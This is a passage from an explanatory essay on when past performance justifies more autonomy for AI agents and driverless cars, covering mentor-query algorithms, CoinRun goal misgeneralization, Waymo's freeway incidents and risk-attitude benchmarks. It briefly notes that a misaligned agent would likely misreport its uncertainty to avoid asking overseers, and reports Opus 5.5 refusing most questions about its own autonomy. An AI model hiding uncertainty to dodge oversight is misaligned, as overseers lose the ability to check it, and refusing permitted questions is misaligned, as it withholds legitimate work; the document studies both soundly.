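### When similar cases are not similar

Local generalization is the assumption that an answer about one case carries over to similar cases. Anyone who uses the proof must say which cases count as similar and how quickly an answer becomes unreliable as cases grow less similar. People who promote an agent after a good trial usually make the same assumption without stating it.

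The assumption is necessary. Suppose the mentor acts differently only in one narrow band of cases, and any wrong action is fatal. Although this pattern is simple, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks the mentor about a vanishing share of cases will almost certainly make a fatal mistake eventually, because it probably won't find the band in time.

In the follow-up paper's medical example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as nearly the same. Similarly, a measure based on the wording of the request would have treated Yue's two inboxes as nearly the same, even though the size of the inbox determined whether the agent kept its instructions. With that measure, the agent would have had no reason to ask.

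*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) shows how this can happen in a trained agent. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to go right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it on its way to the wall. The mentor was a second agent that had trained on levels like these.

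Asking for help improved the results, but when the agent asked because it was unsure which move to make, it usually asked too late, after it had passed the coin and reached the wall. Asking at random moments worked much better, and about as well as using a standard anomaly detector.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The system that received the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the agent's internal representation of the screen, asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often were. They conclude that the agent's internal representation didn't include the coin. If so, no measure of similarity based on that representation could have detected that the coin had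 moved.

In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports that more sophisticated detectors also failed to beat random asking in a newer version of the experiment. The best methods were simple. One asked with a fixed chance at every moment, so the longer a level went on, the more likely it was to have asked. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm.

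### Actions that change what comes next

An agent that avoids every catastrophe may still be useless, and its actions may determine which situations it faces later. The follow-up paper covers both problems with an agent that has to earn reward, can't start again, and may reach situations from which it can't go back. Earlier work on conservative exploration had to assume that the agent would eventually return to every situation.

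Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn from the same starting point, so if the agent goes to Hell, every later step counts as a loss. Some other work compares the agent with the mentor only in the situations the agent reaches. By that standard, an agent that went to Hell would have a perfect score from then on, because no action there makes any difference.

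They prove that an algorithm similar to the one above makes both the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero. The proof first adds up, over all steps, how much the effects of the agent's actions differ from those of the mentor's. Each difference can affect all later rewards, so the total loss over T steps may be up to T + 1 times this sum. If the differences add up to 0.01 over 1,000 steps, and each step is worth at most 1 point, the agent loses at most about 10 points. The average loss therefore approaches zero if the sum of the differences does.

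The result is strong for such a general setting, but the algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it needs to measure distances perfectly. Real agents can fall far short of that, as CoinRun shows.

### Do language models know when to stop?

Language-model agents don't usually calculate distances, so a simpler approach is to tell them when to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models with 144 simulated tasks, such as transferring money or handling medical records. Each request was harmless but left out something important. The models tried every task with three prompts: a basic one that didn't mention quitting, one that allowed the agent to quit at any time, and one that required it to quit in certain situations, such as when it couldn't rule out harm from any available action. Another language model scored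 each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, and the specific instructions raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03 with the specific instructions. The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Safety, basic prompt | Safety, specific instructions | Tasks quit with specific instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
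| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

In one task, the user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With the basic prompt, the agent picked the first one. With permission to quit, it recognised the ambiguity but still sent the money. It stopped to ask which address was right only when it had the specific instructions.

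The safety gain comes partly from the scoring, because an agent that does nothing risky gets full marks for safety. All the tasks were ambiguous, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agents would stop unnecessarily on clear ones. Plaut also acknowledges that the study didn't test a prompt that encouraged safety without mentioning quitting. The study shows that instructions can make some models more cautious, but not that the models can tell which tasks are dangerous.

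Asking the right question is harder than stopping. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on database queries and software tasks, with three attempts at each. When given all the information they needed, leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 64–88% of the software tasks. When they had to decide when to ask a person, the best model solved 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks. GPT models rarely asked and started work without noticing that information was missing. The study also found that training can improve the ability to ask. These tasks test whether an agent notices missing information, which is only part of recognising danger.

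### Autonomy one case at a time

Viewed as a promotion rule, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm lets an agent act alone in a case if the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough case. The agent therefore never gains a whole category of work at once, and it must first ask the mentor about any new kind of task, however good its record on other tasks. Unlike a cumulative loss budget, the algorithm gives no credit for success on easy work, because only the mentor's answers widen what the agent may do.

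Asking a mentor offers a way around the overlap problem. In the refund lottery, the company had to let some bad refunds through to learn how often they happened, but a mentor can answer a question about a dangerous case before anyone acts. The drawback is that the answers show only what the mentor would do, so nobody learns how the agent would handle a task the mentor always refuses.

The longer an agent will work, the closer a case must be. With one feature, the follow-up algorithm sets the distance at 1/√T, where T is the number of decisions. The distance is 0.01 for 10,000 decisions and 0.001 for a million. A company that extends an agent's deployment should therefore require closer matches, because small risks have more chances to add up.

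An agent may ask fewer questions because it has become more competent, because its work has become repetitive, or because the measure of similarity is too loose. The random questions in step 2 can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose an agent classifies 10,000 cases as familiar, and software sends a random 500 of them to the mentor before the agent acts. If the mentor disagrees with 5 of the agent's proposed actions, the disagreement rate is about 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 2.3%. The software should choose these cases and measure similarity outside the agent's control, because a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking, as Plaut concedes.

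### What the mentor has to provide

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent that meets it can still be unsafe if the mentor is. If the mentor has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, and an agent with no regret does equally badly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

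A competent mentor also needs time. If 100 agents each handle 1,000 tasks a day and ask about 5% of them, they ask 5,000 questions a day. At two minutes each, answering them is full-time work for about 21 people. Those people may be tempted to approve requests without reading them properly, and then the stored answers no longer show what a careful mentor would do.

The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of features. For a million decisions with one feature, the follow-up algorithm asks at random in about 3% of cases. With ten features it asks in about 53%, and the share wouldn't fall to 10% until the agent had 10²² decisions to make. These figures exclude questions about unfamiliar cases. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions.

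The mentor must be able to judge the case from what the agent shows them, but the agent may leave out something important. The model also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, and a car approaching an obstacle can't wait for an answer.

An agent without a mentor can decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either follow a policy it learned earlier or do nothing, which is always safe. The policy works well in one familiar situation. Its reward can fall only gradually as situations become less familiar, but there is no limit to how low it can go. Their algorithm tries the policy in situations near the familiar one, stops using it where the results are clearly bad, and does nothing in situations too far from the familiar one. If cases come independently from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's average loss approaches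 zero.

But they prove that no algorithm can guarantee this when every case is far from the familiar one, and the agent then has to keep doing nothing. An agent with a record only on safe tasks may be in this position when it faces the withheld ones. Doing nothing must also be safe, which it isn't for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

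## Driverless cars: from city streets to freeways

Driverless cars often have no time to ask a mentor, so the companies that build them have relied on long driving records, first with a person ready to take over and later without one. These companies have expanded to new kinds of road as good results came in. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven in cities for years before it began offering the public driverless rides on freeways in November 2025. A year later, California barred its cars from freeways but let them keep driving in cities.

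Whether the city record justified the move to freeways depends on how much any driving record can prove about safety, and on how much of that evidence applies to a different kind of road.

### The 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

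This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would take about 5 billion miles to show that they were any safer. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

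When Kalra and Paddock did these sums, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By 2020 the project had become Waymo and had passed 20 million (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). In November 2026, Fortune reported that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

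That is almost exactly the RAND figure, but the total alone doesn't show how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers. The same software has to drive all 275 million miles without a death, on the same mix of roads and weather that the human rate covers, including freeways, country roads and snow.

### Starting from a belief one can defend

The RAND calculation leaves out anything engineers knew before the cars went on the road. Bayesian inference uses that knowledge to set a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But with few or no failures to learn from, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

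Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who states only the few beliefs they can defend. The method then searches all the priors that fit these beliefs and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to the RAND question. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road tests, that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The least favourable prior puts this 90% at exactly 100 times safer and the other 10% at a death rate just above the human one, where the cars are less safe than human drivers but the difference is as hard as possible to detect.

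The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the cars are good. A good fleet has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a bad one has a 47% chance. If the fleet drives that far without a death, the odds become 9 × 0.99/0.47, or about 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. Because of the prior belief, the assessor needs about 200 million fewer miles than RAND's figure. An assessor who started out only 10% confident would need 476 million miles, about 200 million more than RAND's figure.

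RAND's 95% means that cars more dangerous than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of such a long clean run. The Bayesian 95% is the probability that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, given what the assessor believed at the start.

That belief needs support of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulations, or from a separate safety system that does something simple, such as stopping the car. Engineers can check such a system by conventional methods, but they can't do the same for the machine learning that drives the car. A safety system simple enough to verify may not handle everything that happens in traffic, though, so 90% confidence is hard to justify for an ordinary road car.

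A death during testing also raises this method's requirement from 69 million miles to roughly 1.6 billion, by the formula of Zhao and colleagues. Under the least favourable prior, good cars then have the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, one per 10¹⁵ miles in their example, so a death is overwhelming evidence that the cars are bad.

### Letting a small fleet earn a larger one

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask how likely a fleet is to get through a limited period, such as the next year, without a mishap. This is an easier question than whether the cars are, over their whole lifetime, as safe as human drivers. If that probability is high enough, the company runs the fleet for that period and uses the clean record to justify a longer period or a larger fleet.

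The formula comes from an earlier paper, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. The assessor states one belief, the probability P that the software has no dangerous faults. If it does have faults, each trip ends in a mishap with some unknown probability q. After a number of clean trips ("past"), the probability that the next trips ("future") will also be clean is

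R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past + future)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^past]

Since nobody knows q, the assessor uses the value that makes R lowest. A fleet with a high q would probably have had a mishap already, and one with a very low q will probably get through the next period too, so the worst value is somewhere in between.

Suppose P is 90% and a fleet of fixed size has driven for a year without a mishap. At the worst value of q, a faulty fleet would have had a 69% chance of a clean first year and an 11% chance (0.69⁶) of six clean years. So R, the probability of five more clean years, is (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.11)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69), or 94%. Without the clean first year, the assessor could have guaranteed only the original 90% over a long future.

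Bishop and colleagues call the period that meets a required confidence the "confidence horizon". They calculated how large P has to be for horizons of different lengths:

| Length of the horizon | P needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the clean record | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal to the clean record | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times the clean record | 84% | 92% | 98% |
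| 100 times the clean record | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the bottom row, the assessor must start out almost as confident as they hope to end up, so the record adds very little. The record helps most when the next step is no larger than the experience so far.

The paper's example for ordinary road cars starts with one test car that drives 10,000 km a month. The company is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million km, and wants 90% confidence that each step will go without a mishap. The horizon is then three times the record. After a clean month with one car, the company can run three cars for a month, and after that nine. By the end of the third month it has 13 clean vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. (A rate of one per 100 million km isn't zero, but it adds only about 1% to the risk over the first 100 vehicle-months, so the formula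 is close enough.)

The horizon is shorter for a growing fleet. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. A record that would cover the next five years for a fixed fleet then covers √6 − 1, or about 1.45 years. Bishop and colleagues also describe a company that runs five vehicles in a controlled setting, such as a mine, for two years, after which its horizon is ten years. If it then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months.

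This problem is much worse for software agents, because they can be copied without a factory. If a company has run one agent for a year without a mishap and has a horizon of five years, switching on 1,000 copies would use up the whole horizon in less than two days.

The method is weakest at the start. The first car has no record, so in its first month the company has only its prior belief to justify the risk to other people on the road. A mishap at any stage removes all confidence, because it proves that the software has a fault. That is reasonable early on, but any large fleet of ordinary cars will eventually have an accident, even if it is safer than human drivers. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for the early months of such a fleet.

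They also assume that past and future trips are of the same kind. A company can't use a summer record to predict winter driving, for example. Bootstrapping can justify more cars on the same streets, but it gives no horizon for a kind of road the cars haven't driven on.

### When the record comes from somewhere else

After such a change, companies usually either count the old record in full or ignore it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose something in between. Their example is a car that has driven in a city through the winter and is about to drive there in summer. Bad conditions such as rain and darkness make up 14% of the driving situations in winter and 9% in summer, which gives some reason to think that summer is no more dangerous.

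The aim is to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 situations in summer. The assessor has to state how confident they are that its failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter, and in the example they are 90% confident. They are also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 situations.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that after 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this to about 89.9%, roughly the same increase as another 120 summer situations would give. More winter driving beyond that adds very little confidence.

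These figures appear to be slightly too high. Imagine an 80% chance that the summer failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, and a 20% chance that it is just over 1 in 1,000. This fits the stated beliefs, yet after 200 clean summer situations it gives a confidence of only 82.7%. Working out the least favourable prior for the whole example, with 1,000 clean winter situations and 200 clean summer ones, gives the following:

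| Confidence that summer is no worse | Guaranteed confidence in the summer claim |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 95% | 89% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 80% | 76% |

If we are 90% confident that the car drives no worse in summer than in winter, there may still be a 10% chance that it is perfect in winter and unacceptable in summer. No amount of winter driving can rule that out, so the benefit of doing more of it levels off.

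Including the old record can even lower the guaranteed figure, from 83% without it to 76% in the last row. The stated beliefs also allow for a car that is good in summer and terrible in winter. A clean winter record rules out this car, which removes some of the support for the claim about summer. In this example, an assessor who is less than about 87% confident that summer is no worse than winter would do better to leave the winter record out.

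The confidence figure therefore matters more than the length of the city-street record, and it has to come from knowledge of both city streets and freeways. Comparing how often bad conditions occur in each setting is a sensible way to estimate it, but only for conditions someone has thought to list.

### New software and missing details

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume the software stays fixed and leave updates to future work. In an earlier paper, Zhao and colleagues treat a new version much like a new setting, so the old version's record counts only to the extent that someone can justify believing the new version is no worse. Updates are frequent while a company is still developing its cars. Bishop and colleagues warn that even a repair may not help, because fixing one fault in a machine-learning system can cause another, and the failure rate may rise and fall without clearly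 improving.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues studied 51 months of Waymo data on how often safety drivers take over from the software. They found the data useful for planning tests but advise against treating a fall in takeovers as proof of safety, because drivers who have come to trust a car may pay less attention and miss moments when they should step in.

The amount of detail in the record also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether to allow a car's planned manoeuvre or intervene. In their illustration, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that showed only "four failures" could equally describe four needless stops or four missed obstacles. Salako and Muhammad show that using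 such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

Caution can backfire in this way because a pessimistic assumption sometimes makes good results look more impressive than they are. In an example from Strigini and Povyakalo, an assessor assumes that faulty software would fail on almost every trip, so a handful of trips without a failure seems to prove that the software has no faults.

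If the monitor intervenes by braking and no crash follows, even a detailed log doesn't show whether the car would have hit anything otherwise. This is the same selective-labels problem as in the bail courts. Engineers deal with it by simulating what would have happened without the intervention, so the answer depends on how accurate the simulation is.

The calculations so far all treat each mile or trip as an independent test. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) drop this assumption, since a sudden change in driving conditions could cause a series of mistakes. They find that if an assessor isn't confident enough in the system to begin with, a long run of clean tests can eventually lower their confidence. A clean run may mean the car is safe, but it may also mean its failures come in clusters and the first cluster hasn't happened yet.

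### Waymo's first year on the freeway

Waymo was the first company to offer fully driverless taxi rides on US freeways, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. It first offered them in the San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix areas, to customers who had chosen the freeway option in its app. Waymo could draw on its record in cities and on its usual preparations for expansion, which include closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads.

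In May 2026 Elliot Slade, a passenger in the Bay Area, posted a video of a ride on a freeway that was closed for roadworks. Slade wrote that the car sped up to highway speed among the construction trucks, drove through cones and left the police behind (SFist, 2026). Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month after several of its cars had driven on closed sections. It said it had found "an area of improvement" in how its cars handled construction zones (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). Waymo resumed the rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. It also recalled more than 3,800 cars over the problem, after its cars had entered highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 News, *10 freeway closure*).

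On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the DMV acted because cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions and earlier restrictions.

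Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country too. Freeways had been open to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident and its cars hit nothing. By mid-November it was working with the DMV to resume the rides.

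Waymo had followed much of the bootstrapping advice by opening freeways in a few areas first and returning to one city before the others. But the July relaunch used repaired software, and under Bishop and colleagues' model the earlier mishaps had already reduced confidence to nothing, so the new version needed its own record. After only 14 weeks, three cars made the mistake that the repair was supposed to prevent.

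### What the city miles could and could not cover

According to Fortune, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes over the 270 million miles than comparable human drivers would have been. That difference is too large to be due to chance. Even if human drivers would have had only 200 injury crashes over that distance, Waymo's cars would have had 36, and the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 75% to 87%. The figure comes from Waymo's own analysis and depends on how the company chose the comparable drivers, but it is strong evidence about the roads where the cars did most of their driving.

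Most of that driving must have been on city streets, because the public freeway service had run for only about six months of the period, in a few areas. City driving involves thousands of encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, parked cars and drivers who turn without looking. Some of the skills, such as keeping a distance from the car in front, should transfer to freeways. Before the freeway launch, someone could reasonably have argued that freeways were no worse than city streets for injury crashes, since they have no crossings and few people on foot.

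That argument doesn't extend to closures. On a city street, a car confused by cones can usually slow down or stop without much danger. On a freeway, it reaches the cones at high speed, the closed lane may look like open road once it is past them, and workers may be standing further along. City streets also have no close equivalent to highway patrol cars holding back traffic across every lane. An assessor would have needed to estimate separately whether freeways were "no worse" for each of these events, and could not have done so from 270 million city miles.

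Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would not have revealed the problem on freeways either. If none of the 13 or more entries into construction zones injured anyone, they would not affect that figure, and neither would more entries like them. Bishop and colleagues recommend counting potential accidents where possible, including any time a car breaks the safety limits set for it, because these show up long before anyone gets hurt.

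Counting miles or trips hides rare situations, even on the right kind of road. Suppose a car meets an active closure on one freeway trip in 500 and wrongly enters 5% of the closures it meets. In 3,000 trips it would meet about six closures, and it would have a 74% chance of handling all six correctly. The company would then have 3,000 freeway trips without a failure and an upper bound of 0.1% on failures per trip. That bound is correct, but it is little evidence of how the car handles closures. To show that the car enters fewer than 1% of the closures it meets, the company needs about 300 closures without a mistake, which would take about 150,000 trips.

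The closures also need to differ from one another. The three cars that entered the closure on 5 November presumably ran the same software and saw much the same cones, so they were closer to one test than to three. Extra miles past the same roadworks therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of miles past different ones.

California's response was narrower than a general ban. Under rules introduced in 2026, the California DMV can limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive, so it could bar the cars from freeways while letting the city service continue. The cars' record on city streets remained good evidence of how they would drive there.

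The restriction covers Waymo's permits for public service and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so tests with a human driver at the wheel appear to remain possible. The driver can prevent a wrong turn into a closure, and engineers can work out afterwards what the car would have done. Waymo could also stage 300 closures on a private track, varying the cones, lights and lorries, without putting road workers at risk. Staged closures may be tidier than real ones, though, so the company would still need a count from real freeways before removing the driver again.

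## Tests of whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks and higher stakes

Waymo had to expose its cars to freeway closures to learn how they would handle them. Researchers who study software agents can run this kind of test more easily. They train an agent on some tasks, then test it on others in a simulation, where mistakes harm nobody. They can also raise the sums of money or the rewards in the simulation and see whether the agent behaves differently.

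In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety carries over to new tasks as well as skill does. They used two teachers that completed the same tasks. The safe teacher avoided forbidden situations or prepared for things to go wrong, while the unsafe one ignored such risks. Each teacher had a student agent that learned to copy it on training tasks, and the researchers then measured how far the student's actions differed from the teacher's on new tasks. If safety carried over as well as skill, both students would copy their teachers about equally well on the new tasks.

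### Why a similar task can need a different safe solution

A theorem by Slutzky and colleagues gives a reason to expect the safe student to do worse. It covers a machine whose state, such as its position and speed, changes by simple linear rules at each step. A controller acts on the machine to keep a penalty low, and the task sets how much each kind of deviation adds to that penalty. The best controller without a safety requirement minimises the average penalty under random disturbances, while the best one with a safety requirement minimises the penalty under the worst disturbances of a given total size.

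The theorem compares the Lipschitz constants of the safe and unsafe solutions. A solution's Lipschitz constant is the most it changes per unit of change in the task, and it plays the same role as L in the local generalization assumption for agents that ask a mentor. Suppose the constant is 5 for the safe solution and 1 for the unsafe one. To guarantee the same accuracy by copying the nearest known solution, the safe agent needs training tasks five times closer together. That means about five times as many tasks if they vary in one respect, and 125 times as many if they vary in three.

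Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ratio of the two constants can be arbitrarily large. The ratio depends partly on how quickly the machine settles by itself. With the values from one of their simulations, the theorem guarantees a ratio of at least 4.9 if no more than 5% of any deviation remains after one step. If more than about 24% can remain, the guaranteed ratio falls below 1, and the theorem no longer shows that the safe solution changes more sharply. In their simulations, the safe solution consistently changed more sharply, even for random systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

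A large constant shows only that the solution changes sharply somewhere, so most new tasks could still be easy. The researchers therefore also trained neural networks to predict the best controller for each task. After 64,000 training tasks, the error on new tasks was 0.14% for the unsafe controller and 12.7% for the safe one. (These are squared errors as a share of the squared size of the correct answer.)

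### A drone and a customer database

In the next experiment, neural networks learned to fly a simulated four-rotor drone to a target by copying a teacher. Each student trained on flights to 30 targets and then had to reach 10 new ones. One safe teacher steered around 25 forbidden cubes, and another had learned to cope with an adversary that pushed the drone with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. All the students copied their teachers almost perfectly on familiar targets. On new targets, the error was 0.25% for the unsafe teacher's student, 1.4% for the student that had to avoid the cubes and 1.9% for the one that had to cope with the pushes.

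The safe students' errors were about six and eight times as large, but still small in absolute terms. The researchers don't report how often the drone entered a forbidden cube. A slightly wrong rotor command may be harmless in open space but cause a collision near an obstacle. The student received only its own state and the target's position, so it had to infer the cubes' locations from the teacher's flights. A real drone would usually have a map or a camera.

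The third experiment is closer to office work. A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, learned to create and update customer records in a simulated web browser. The teacher was a much larger model, GPT-5.2. In its safe version, it had instructions to follow seven rules, such as notifying the user before saving personal data and warning them before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits. There were 30 kinds of task, of which the student trained on 24. The table shows how often its next action differed from the teacher's:

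| Student's teacher | Familiar tasks with new details | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

Some of this evidence supports transfer. Ordinary skill carried over almost completely to new kinds of task. Safe behaviour also carried over to new examples of familiar tasks, such as the same form for a different customer. Errors increased greatly only when safe behaviour was tested on new kinds of task.

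The warnings alone could account for that increase. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions to complete the same tasks that took the unsafe teacher 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions were extra steps required by the rules. If the safe teacher's student copied the other actions as well as the unsafe teacher's student did, it must have got about 22% of the extra steps wrong on familiar tasks and 91% on new ones. These estimates are rough because they assume that extra steps are equally common in both sets of tasks. The scoring also required an exact match, so a correct warning in slightly different words counted as an error. The score therefore doesn't show whether the student left out most of the warnings or only reworded them, which an operator would need to know.

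The experiments by Slutzky and colleagues show that an agent can be good at a new task without being safe at it, so operators should measure competence and safety separately. The experiments don't show that a large model with written rules would fail in the same way. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only agents that learn by imitation, and their student had to infer the seven rules from the teacher's actions. Most operators would put the rules in the agent's instructions, which might help it apply them to a new kind of record.

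A test of whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks needs many kinds of task as well as many examples of each. Suppose a company holds back six kinds of task, chosen at random, and the agent behaves safely on all of them. The 95% upper confidence bound on the share of all kinds where it would behave unsafely is still 39%, and trying more examples of the same six kinds doesn't lower it.

### Larger sums, more caution

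The stakes can also rise while an agent's task stays the same. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that manages $1,000 of investments as a trial before it takes control of someone's retirement savings. The trial is useful only if the model handles large sums the same way it handles small ones.

The researchers offered language models a choice between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble with even odds, such as one that paid either $5 or $15, for an average of $10. They varied the guaranteed sum to find where each model stopped choosing the gamble. A risk-neutral model would switch at $10, while one that switched at $9.50 would be giving up 5% of the average payout for certainty. They then repeated the test with larger gambles, up to an average of $10 million.

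| Model | Discount accepted at $10 | Discount accepted at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B | under 4% | under 4% |

The first four models became more cautious as the sums grew, while the two in the last row hardly changed. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why. The cautious models may have picked up a human habit from their training data, since people in experiments with real money also avoid risk more when the stakes are high. Their later training may also have taught them to be careful when decisions have serious consequences.

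Suppose Opus 5 became more cautious by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the sum at stake. To avoid a gamble, it would then accept about 8% less than the average payout in a $1,000 trial and 13% less when deciding about $500,000. Offered an even chance of $250,000 or $750,000, it would accept a certain $436,000 instead, while someone who had watched the trial would expect it to require about $458,000. Some savers would welcome the extra caution, because a large loss shortly before retirement is hard to make up. But a client who had chosen the model for the risks it took in the trial would get a different investment policy from the one they had tested.

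Repeating the trial wouldn't reveal this. In a separate test with small gambles for tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost the same answer every time, even when the researchers reworded the question or changed the order of the options. It still became more cautious when the sums grew. Opus 5 was much less steady, and changing such details moved its switching point by up to 1.5 tokens in a gamble worth 10 on average. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the others, but its own figures show the opposite.)

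The study also found evidence that models' responses to risk carry over to new situations. The researchers measured how each model responded to the size and spread of purely numerical gambles, and used this to predict its choices in 21 other situations. Some had payoffs in tokens that might determine a person's income or an AI system's computing power, and the rest were realistic decisions in areas such as medicine, farming and public transport. The predictions were close for Sonnet 5 in every situation, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro in all but one. Their predecessors were less consistent. The situation shifted Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in 13 cases and Sonnet 4's in 11.

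The exception for all three models was an investment decision, choosing a fund for a teachers' pension, where they were more cautious than their other choices suggested. Consistent behaviour in 20 other situations therefore didn't make a model predictable in the one most like managing someone's savings.

Opus 5 was more cautious than its numerical choices predicted in nine of the 13 realistic situations, especially when the decision concerned its own autonomy, influence or resources. The next version, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. On the question about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain option came first. Opus 5 had refused none of its 17,750 questions, so its record would not have predicted Opus 5.5's refusals.

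The models made only hypothetical choices and managed no money. Every gamble had even odds, but safety often depends on a small chance of a very bad result. The researchers also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict whether an agent will take a dangerous shortcut in its work.

### Raising the reward for breaking a rule

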